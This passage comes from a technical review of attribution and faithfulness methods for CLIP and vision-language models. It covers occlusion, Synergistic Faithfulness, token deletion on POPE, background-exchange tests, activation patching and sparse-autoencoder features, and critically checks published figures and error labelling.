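Both parts of the score are zero until the map's order has reached both the patch and the word. If that happens at share *t*, the complete score is 1 − *t* when both are needed and −(1 − *t*) when either suffices.

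| Map | Score if both are needed | Score if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the patch and the word first | Close to 1 | Close to −1 |
| Ranks everything at random | 0.33 on average | −0.33 on average |
| Ranks the patch and the word last | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

Synergistic Faithfulness works as intended when the model needs both the image and the text. When either suffices, the map that identifies the evidence gets the lowest score, and the map that ranks it last gets the highest. The score therefore measures whether a map identifies synergy between image and text. A faithful map of redundant evidence scores low, as it does on the deletion test that the score was meant to replace. The score also cannot separate clusters within the image, because the test hides the top-ranked patches together, even if they include both a bird and the stream around it.

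#### Results and validation

AttnLRP, which traces contributions backwards through the attention layers, had the highest average score, 0.102. Attention rollout scored 0.101, although it had the worst ImageNet deletion scores in the CCI study. TAM and LLaVA-CAM, both designed for generative vision-language models, scored 0.081 each, and random attribution scored 0.073.

Ky and colleagues conclude that methods built for these models favour conspicuous objects over the joint use of image and text. AttnLRP does outperform random attribution in their statistical model (p < 0.001), but by only 0.029, while scores for individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The ranking may also depend on how many questions have redundant evidence, since a method loses points for finding it. Implementation matters too. Ky and colleagues approximated integrated gradients with only five steps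 and left out a recommended AttnLRP rule for the image encoder because it caused numerical errors.

The score depends more on the model than on the attribution method. On RePOPE, random attribution scores 0.126 with InternVL-3.5, while AttnLRP scores 0.032 with LLaVA-1.5. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing methods on the same model.

To check the formula, Ky and colleagues compared it with the Shapley interaction index, which averages the interaction between two players over all combinations of the others. An exact calculation with thousands of patches and words is impossible, so they reduced the game to eight players, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The top-ranked patches formed one player, the top-ranked words another, and mixed groups of the remaining patches and words formed the other six. Over 200 examples, their score had a rank correlation of ρ = 0.92 with the exact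 index for this smaller game.

The agreement is plausible because the formula computes the same interaction as the index, but for only two of the possible backgrounds, one with everything else visible and one with everything else hidden. The formula took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the exact index. The correlation shows that the formula approximates the index well, but not that a high value identifies a faithful map, since the correlation was 0.90 even for random maps.

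As published, Synergistic Faithfulness cannot score a CCI map, because the metric needs a ranking of the words as well as the patches. Ky and colleagues excluded Eagle for the same reason.

### Scores that survive the loss of most image tokens

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found flat curves without using any attribution map. They deleted random image tokens before the language model could read them and measured accuracy on POPE. With 75 per cent of the tokens gone, accuracy fell by only about 3 per cent for Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-12B did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens removed than with all of them. (The paper's formula defines the ratio as the share of tokens kept, but its text and figure treat it as the share removed.)

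Random deletion leaves some tokens in almost every cluster. If an object covers 40 tokens and each has a 75 per cent chance of being deleted, ten remain on average, and the chance of losing all 40 is about one in 100,000. As Lan and colleagues acknowledge, the remaining tokens may also carry information from the deleted ones. The result is therefore evidence that similar tokens are redundant with one another, but hiding a whole cluster could still have a large effect.

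All seven models that Lan and colleagues tested fell close to chance without an image, so the flat curve does not show that the models answer from the question alone. The redundancy on POPE must therefore be largely within the image.

To see how much the object itself matters, they took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out either the area inside the object's exact outline or its whole bounding box. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for three of the models.

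| Model | Original image | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Lan and colleagues infer that the surroundings support the answer. A black shape can also reveal the object's silhouette, which may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of masking. Even with a black box, the object could still be behind it. When an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" in 34 per cent of cases, far fewer than with the black box. The removal operator therefore probably causes some of the apparent insensitivity. LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" in 63 per cent of cases after the replacement, when every such answer was wrong.

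A tester can detect weaker support before the answer changes by tracking the margin

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

Lan and colleagues found that masking or replacing the object lowered the margins, although most stayed well above those for no image at all.

The flatness of the curve also depends on which tokens are removed. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) compares methods that discard or merge image tokens to save computation. Qwen2.5-VL's average POPE accuracy was 84.36 per cent with all its tokens and ranged from 65.39 to 85.03 per cent across these methods, so redundancy does not protect a model from every kind of removal.

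POPE is also an easy test of the information left after token removal. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) warns that a high POPE score is not evidence that a model can still read fine detail or judge relations between objects. For example, a few tokens from a bus may be enough to confirm that a bus is present, but not to read its number.

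## From an important region to what the model uses

The claim that CLIP uses water to recognise a water ouzel can mean several things. Occlusion directly tests only one of them, which is whether hiding the water lowers the picture's similarity to "water ouzel". The difference between these meanings matters for CCI's main application, in which Agarwal and colleagues try to find out which of CLIP's mistakes come from the background.

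### Four claims about a region

| Claim | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Hide the region and keep the rest | The output changes |
| Sufficiency | Keep the region and hide the rest | The output stays the same |
| Exchange | Put other real content in the region | The output changes to match the new content |
| Internal use | Change what a particular layer reads from the region | The output changes as an account of that layer predicts |

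Occlusion supports only a limited claim of necessity. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines causes by interventions on a trained model's input. A set of input values is necessary if the output does not occur unless the input lies in that set. If the water were strictly necessary, CLIP would never output "water ouzel" with anything else in its place. CCI tests only one alternative, the absence of those patches, with the rest of a single image left visible. A large drop shows that the match depended on the cluster under those conditions, but not how CLIP would respond to a lawn in the same place.

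The same paper calls a set sufficient if placing the input in it is enough to produce the output. A region can be sufficient without being necessary, like the goldfish whose bowl is also enough to identify the class, and a CCI map misses such regions. A region can also be necessary without being sufficient, like the bird that contributes only together with a stream. Insertion tests measure sufficiency, so CCI's good insertion scores suggest that its top clusters are often enough for a correct answer, but these scores are averages and do not show that the top clusters in any one map are sufficient.

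In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show how to divide an image into sufficient and necessary parts. Their δ-complete explanations must produce the right label with a minimum confidence, and a 1-complete explanation gets the same confidence as the original image. In their experiments, different models had different patterns of sufficiency, necessity and completeness, so a tester has to measure these separately for each model.

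*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that finding the smallest sufficient or necessary set of pixels is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Even 196 patches have about 10⁵⁹ subsets. The paper therefore solves relaxed versions of the problem and uses them to study whether existing attribution methods find small sets of either kind. With K = 7 clusters, a tester can solve the problem exactly by trying all 128 subsets to find the smallest set that preserves the answer and the smallest set whose removal changes it.

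CCI tests necessity in this sense only if it blocks attention in every layer. If it blocks attention only in the last layer, the drops it measures instead give a little evidence about what the model uses internally.

### How CCI labels an error

Agarwal and colleagues sort CLIP's mistakes into types. They first compute a CCI map for the class that CLIP wrongly predicted. Then they outline the objects in the picture with GroundedSAM, a program that finds objects named in a text prompt, and treat everything else as background. They compare the map with the objects and with the background by intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the IoU is higher for the background, they call the error background-driven.

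For the other errors, they ask GPT-4o whether the predicted and correct classes look alike. Confusing a siamang with a chimpanzee counts as a fine-grained error because the two look alike, but confusing a cat with an airplane does not. The prompt names the two classes but doesn't mention the particular image, so GPT-4o is judging how similar the classes are, not why CLIP misclassified that image.

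The GroundedSAM prompt names the class and adds "foreground objects" so that the outline also includes distractors such as a bucket. A mistake caused by another object in the scene therefore does not count as background-driven. This definition is reasonable but narrower than "caused by something other than the labelled object".

A bigger problem is that the map explains the match with the wrong class, while the error depends on whether that match is stronger than the match with the correct class. Suppose CLIP gives a picture a similarity of 0.30 with "water snake" and 0.29 with the correct label, and hiding the water lowers both by 0.04. A map for "water snake" will highlight the water, and the error will probably count as background-driven. Yet with the water hidden, CLIP still prefers "water snake", by 0.26 to 0.25. The audit by Liu and colleagues found that hiding a cluster often lowers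 another class's score more than the target's, which suggests that such cases are common.

A better score would measure how much each cluster contributes to the wrong answer's lead:

$$\Delta m_k = (s^{\text{pred}} - s^{\text{true}}) - (s_k^{\text{pred}} - s_k^{\text{true}})$$

The index *k* again marks similarities measured with cluster *k* hidden. In the example, the water's Δm is zero. CCI's runs of the image encoder already provide the image vectors for this calculation, and these vectors also show whether hiding a cluster restores the correct label.

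### What the percentages are shares of

Agarwal and colleagues apply the procedure to CounterAnimals, a benchmark of photographs of 45 kinds of animals, divided into easy and hard sets by CLIP's accuracy. The hard set is meant to show animals against unusual backgrounds. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassifies 32.1 per cent of the easy set and 46.6 per cent of the hard set. Agarwal and colleagues find background-driven errors of 6.23 per cent on the easy set and 7.26 per cent on the hard set, compared with 9.1 per cent on ImageNet. They conclude that the difference in accuracy between the two sets is a poor measure of reliance on the background.

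These percentages must be shares of the errors, not of all images, because the 60.4 per cent reported for fine-grained errors on CounterAnimals is higher than the error rate on either set. The same holds for COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues' own benchmark. One large CLIP model is wrong on 34.8 per cent of its images with changed backgrounds, but the figure for fine-grained errors is 54.4 per cent.

Multiplying each share by the error rate gives the percentage of all images. The COVAR figures are for OpenAI's ViT-B/16.

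| Images | Misclassified | Background-driven, share of errors | Background-driven, share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimals, easy | 32.1% | 6.23% | 2.0% |
| CounterAnimals, hard | 46.6% | 7.26% | 3.4% |
| COVAR, changed backgrounds | 47.8% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| COVAR, shrunken objects | 75.0% | 33.9% | 25.4% |

Background-driven errors make up similar shares of all errors on the two CounterAnimals sets, but they are about 1.7 times as frequent in the hard set. The hard set's error rate is 14.5 points higher, and background-driven errors account for only 1.4 of those points. If the labels are right, most of the gap comes from something else, as Agarwal and colleagues argue.

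### Small objects and large clusters

For the last row of the table, Agarwal and colleagues placed each picture on a larger canvas and used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to fill in the new surroundings. The object stays in the centre but becomes smaller. They used four scales, with the canvas enlarged up to eight times. They infer from the high share of background-driven errors that CLIP relies more on the background when objects are small.

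That may be true, but the labels would shift towards the background even if CLIP relied only on the object. If "eight times" refers to each side, the original picture occupies 28 by 28 pixels of the 224 by 224 pixel input. That is 1.75 by 1.75 patches, an area of about 3 patches, while an average cluster has 28 patches.

Suppose the top-ranked cluster has 28 patches and contains the whole object, which covers *f* patches, and the program compares only this cluster with the masks. The two overlaps are then

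$$\text{IoU}_{\text{object}} = \frac{f}{28}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{\text{background}} = \frac{28 - f}{196}$$

The background overlap is larger whenever *f* is below 3.5. The next table shows what this means at different scales.

| Canvas enlarged | Area of the original picture | Error counts as background-driven if the object filled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times per side | 49 patches | Less than 7% of the original picture |
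| 4 times per side | 12.3 patches | Less than 29% |
| 8 times per side | 3.1 patches | Any part of it, or all of it |
| 8 times in area | 24.5 patches | Less than 14% |

At eight times per side, an object in an average-sized cluster can never produce a foreground label, whatever CLIP uses. This calculation depends on how the program turns a map with seven weights into a region, which Agarwal and colleagues do not specify. The effect would be stronger if the program compared how much of the cluster lies inside each mask, because the label would then change at 14 patches. It would be weaker if K-means gave small objects their own clusters, which is possible when an object's tokens differ sharply from all the others, as an elephant's might on a railway track.

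The object masks are also less reliable here. Agarwal and colleagues checked GroundedSAM on ImageNet-S, a set of 12,419 ordinary photographs with outlines drawn for 919 classes, and found an average IoU of 0.93. They report no such check on COVAR's generated pictures. A mask that extends two pixels too far on every side has an IoU of 0.93 for a square object 112 pixels wide, but only 0.77 for one 28 pixels wide.

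Differences between models also point to the size problem. Agarwal and colleagues write that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. Their evidence comes from two models trained on DataComp-1B. On shrunken objects, the background-driven share is 50.7 per cent for the version with 32-pixel patches and 30.5 per cent for the version with 16-pixel patches. But of OpenAI's two models, the one with larger patches has the lower share on seven of COVAR's eight subsets. Its share is higher only on shrunken objects (38.2 against 33.9 per cent). A 32-pixel patch can contain a whole shrunken object and some of its surroundings, so a coarse map may overlap the background simply because it cannot separate the two.

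A simple control would be to apply the same labelling to shrunken pictures that CLIP classifies correctly. If the maps for those pictures also mostly overlap the background, object size is a likely cause of the labels. Agarwal and colleagues report the shares only for errors. One of their examples is more convincing. CLIP recognises an African elephant on a railway track at normal size but answers "freight car" when the elephant is small. That answer fits the track, so the evidence does not come from the map alone.

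### Exchanging the background

COVAR also provides a test that needs no attribution map. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used the image editor Emu2 to place every object in 20 new settings, such as a desert, a kitchen or a crowded market. CLIP ViT-B/16 then classified the resulting 33,000 pictures among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average.

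The fall differed greatly between classes. Chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes lost little or nothing, while alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels lost more than 50 points. For the water ouzel, exchange agrees with occlusion, since the CCI map also highlighted the water. For the slug, the two seem to disagree. The CCI map in the method comparison covered the slug's body, which might suggest that CLIP would recognise slugs anywhere. Both results can be true, because a slug's body may be necessary for the match but not enough on an unfamiliar surface, and because a single map cannot represent a whole class.

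The discrepancy in the overall numbers is more serious. CLIP is right on 52.2 per cent of the edited pictures, so its accuracy on the originals must have been about 76 per cent. New backgrounds therefore raised the error rate from about 24 to 48 per cent. But the CCI labels class only 7.5 per cent of the edited pictures as background-driven errors. Even if CLIP made none of those errors on the originals, CCI attributes at least two thirds of the increase to the foreground.

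This discrepancy would arise if many errors came from the loss of a helpful background. For example, CLIP might mistake a water ouzel for another small dark bird when the ouzel is shown on an empty highway instead of by a stream. The map for the wrong answer would cover the bird, so the procedure would label this a foreground-driven, fine-grained error, although changing the background caused it. Occlusion can only measure the effect of what is in the picture, so it would miss the effect of removing the stream. A model can therefore depend strongly on the background even if few of its errors are labeled background-driven.

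Imperfect editing may also explain part of the fall in accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues write that telling Emu2 to change only the background kept the object intact, but they report no measurement of how much the objects changed. They could estimate the effect of editing by having Emu2 replace each background with another of the same kind, such as one stream with another. Any loss of accuracy would then come from the editing rather than an unfamiliar setting.

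Exchange can also show that the answer follows the new content. Agarwal and colleagues list the classes that CLIP predicts most often for each background, averaged over all objects. On railway tracks these are locomotive, bullet train and freight car, and on rocky shores they are water ouzel and hermit crab. The train predictions are better evidence because bullet trains and freight cars are not among COVAR's 33 classes, so every such prediction is wrong. Water ouzels and hermit crabs are among the classes, so some of those predictions may be correct and merely made easier by a suitable background.

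### Moving activations between images

Activation patching applies the idea of exchange inside the network. The tester runs the model on two images, copies some internal vectors from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the output moves towards the first image's output, the copied vectors carry something that affects the answer.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, turn this into an attribution method called CAAP. They run the model on the picture and on a blank image. For each patch, they copy the vectors of the 3-by-3 block centred on it from the picture run into the blank run, in the first two thirds of the layers (16 of 24 in a large CLIP model). The patch's score is the probability that the model then gives to the class.

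CAAP therefore tests something like sufficiency, and it can find redundant evidence that occlusion misses. But the copied vectors come from a complete run on the original picture, in which the patches have already exchanged information, so the vectors at the bird's position may include information about the stream. A high score then shows that the vectors at that position are enough for the answer, but the bird's pixels alone might not be.

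Izadi and colleagues' results suggest that this mixing matters. They stopped after two thirds of the layers because copying vectors from later layers gave less faithful maps, which they attribute to the mixing of context from across the image. Copying a single patch without its neighbours gave the worst results, so one token among many blank ones often carries too little information. It made little difference whether the blank image was white, black, grey or noisy.

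On CLIP ViT-L/14, CAAP has a deletion score of 34.35, well below the 44.27 scored by the best of ten rival methods. Its insertion score of 75.88 is practically the same as RISE's 75.83. CAAP measures sufficiency, so it is odd that it improves only on the test of necessity. Perhaps patches that are sufficient on their own also tend to be necessary, at least in ordinary photographs. The study includes ViT-CX but not CCI, so it does not show which of the two approaches gives better maps for CLIP. Izadi and colleagues also acknowledge that the patched runs have unusual internal activations, a problem similar to missingness bias.

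#### A transformer that counts

A smaller experiment traces more closely what the tokens do. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on an empty background. The shapes fit the patch grid exactly, and the model reached 100 per cent accuracy. Huang and Chang then compared an image of objects A and B with a copy that had B removed.

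In early layers, copying B's token into the image without B changed the answer from 1 to 2. Copying the empty patches into B's place changed it from 2 to 1. The second experiment is close to occlusion, and its result is what one would expect from an occlusion test.

In the middle layers, when Huang and Chang copied object A's token from the image with two objects into the image with one, the answer changed from 1 to 2. This was surprising because A is in both images. The token at A's position must have contained information about B. In the final layers, swapping object tokens no longer had any effect, and only swapping the CLS token changed the answer.

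Huang and Chang also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the count from individual tokens. In the final layers, the probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90 per cent accuracy, although those tokens no longer affected the output. In the middle layers, where exchanging object tokens did change the answer, the probes were much less accurate on them. The model therefore does not necessarily use the information that a probe can find in a token.

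If CLIP behaved like this model, blocking attention only in the last layer would give misleadingly small drops. The experiment covers only 20 pairs of artificial images and one network trained to count, so it cannot show how late CLIP reads from its patches. A tester could repeat it on CLIP with ordinary photographs.

### What a token at one place represents

The counting model raises the question of how often a token in CLIP represents something elsewhere in the picture. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite each token's vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "human face", and researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the patches where it is most active.

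Han and colleagues instead used AttnLRP to trace each activation back to the input patches that caused it. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but AttnLRP traced this activity to spilled pills. They report that the feature responds only when pills appear together with a frowning face. In insertion tests, adding patches in order of their traced importance restored the features' activity faster than adding the patches where the features were most active.

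Han and colleagues then manually reviewed the first 100 features of each layer in CLIP ViT-L/14 and counted those that were active far from their causes. Such features were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14 per cent. The researchers note that this review was subjective. The 14 per cent figure is also a share of features, not of patches or clusters. They identified the causes with an attribution method that they had validated by insertion, so the evidence partly depends on the kind of test in question here.

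Features like "Despair" could also affect CCI's clusters, since K-means might group the patch of floor with the face or the pills.

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) give a further reason not to read meaning directly from a token's position. They compared each patch token with the text for the correct class, as if the patch token were the CLS token. In ordinary classifiers, the object's patches usually match the class better than the background does. This was true of 98.4 per cent of images for one ViT-B/16, but only 2.0 per cent for CLIP ViT-B/16. A map based on these similarities would usually highlight the background, even when CLIP classifies the image correctly because of the object.

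Schaffer and colleagues also prove for a small artificial transformer that this pattern can vary without changing the output. In this transformer, a patch token can represent evidence for a class with either a positive or a negative sign, as long as the next attention step multiplies it by a matching sign. The model gives the same answers in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which sign it uses. Occlusion avoids this problem because it measures the output directly. CCI forms clusters by comparing patch tokens only with one another, and never assumes that a token is important because it resembles the text.

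### Removing a component instead of a region

Some of what a model uses has no particular place in the picture. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) apply deletion and insertion tests to learned components of CLIP's final CLS token. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 components on this token, of which at most 64 are active for any image. If a_j is the activation of component *j* and y the similarity between image and text, the score of the component estimates the drop from setting its activation to zero:

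$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

To test the scores, Dreyer and colleagues set the highest-ranked components to zero one after another, on 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. They report that ranking by this formula lowered the similarity most and, in the insertion test, restored it fastest. The test is circular in a familiar way, because the score estimates the effect of the same operation that the test performs. But the test changes no pixels, so it leaves no silhouettes, and it targets something the model represents instead of an area of the image.

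Dreyer and colleagues then used the method on a medical version of CLIP, with a classifier trained on its image vectors to separate melanomas from other skin lesions. One of the components that contributed most to "not melanoma" responded to a red hue. To check this, they added red to the images. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. Both changes are expected if the component pushes the classifier towards "not melanoma", so two different interventions support the same conclusion.

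Cluster-level occlusion would probably have missed this cue. If the whole image has a red tint, hiding one cluster leaves the tint visible in the others, so grouping similar patches does not solve the redundancy. Hiding every cluster would also hide the lesion. Even if hiding one reddish area caused a large drop, that would not show whether the area's colour, texture or border mattered.

Component deletion has the opposite gap. Dreyer and colleagues analyse the CLS token after the last layer, so their scores do not show which patches activated a component or how the information reached the CLS token. The shortcut also belongs to the classifier they trained on CLIP's image vectors. In their tests on ImageNet classes, matching images with text was less prone to such misleading correlations than a trained classifier, but it had more trouble with ambiguous words such as "crane". If CLIP matches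 a picture of a construction site with the bird sense of "crane", a CCI map could correctly highlight the machine without showing that the ambiguous label caused the error.
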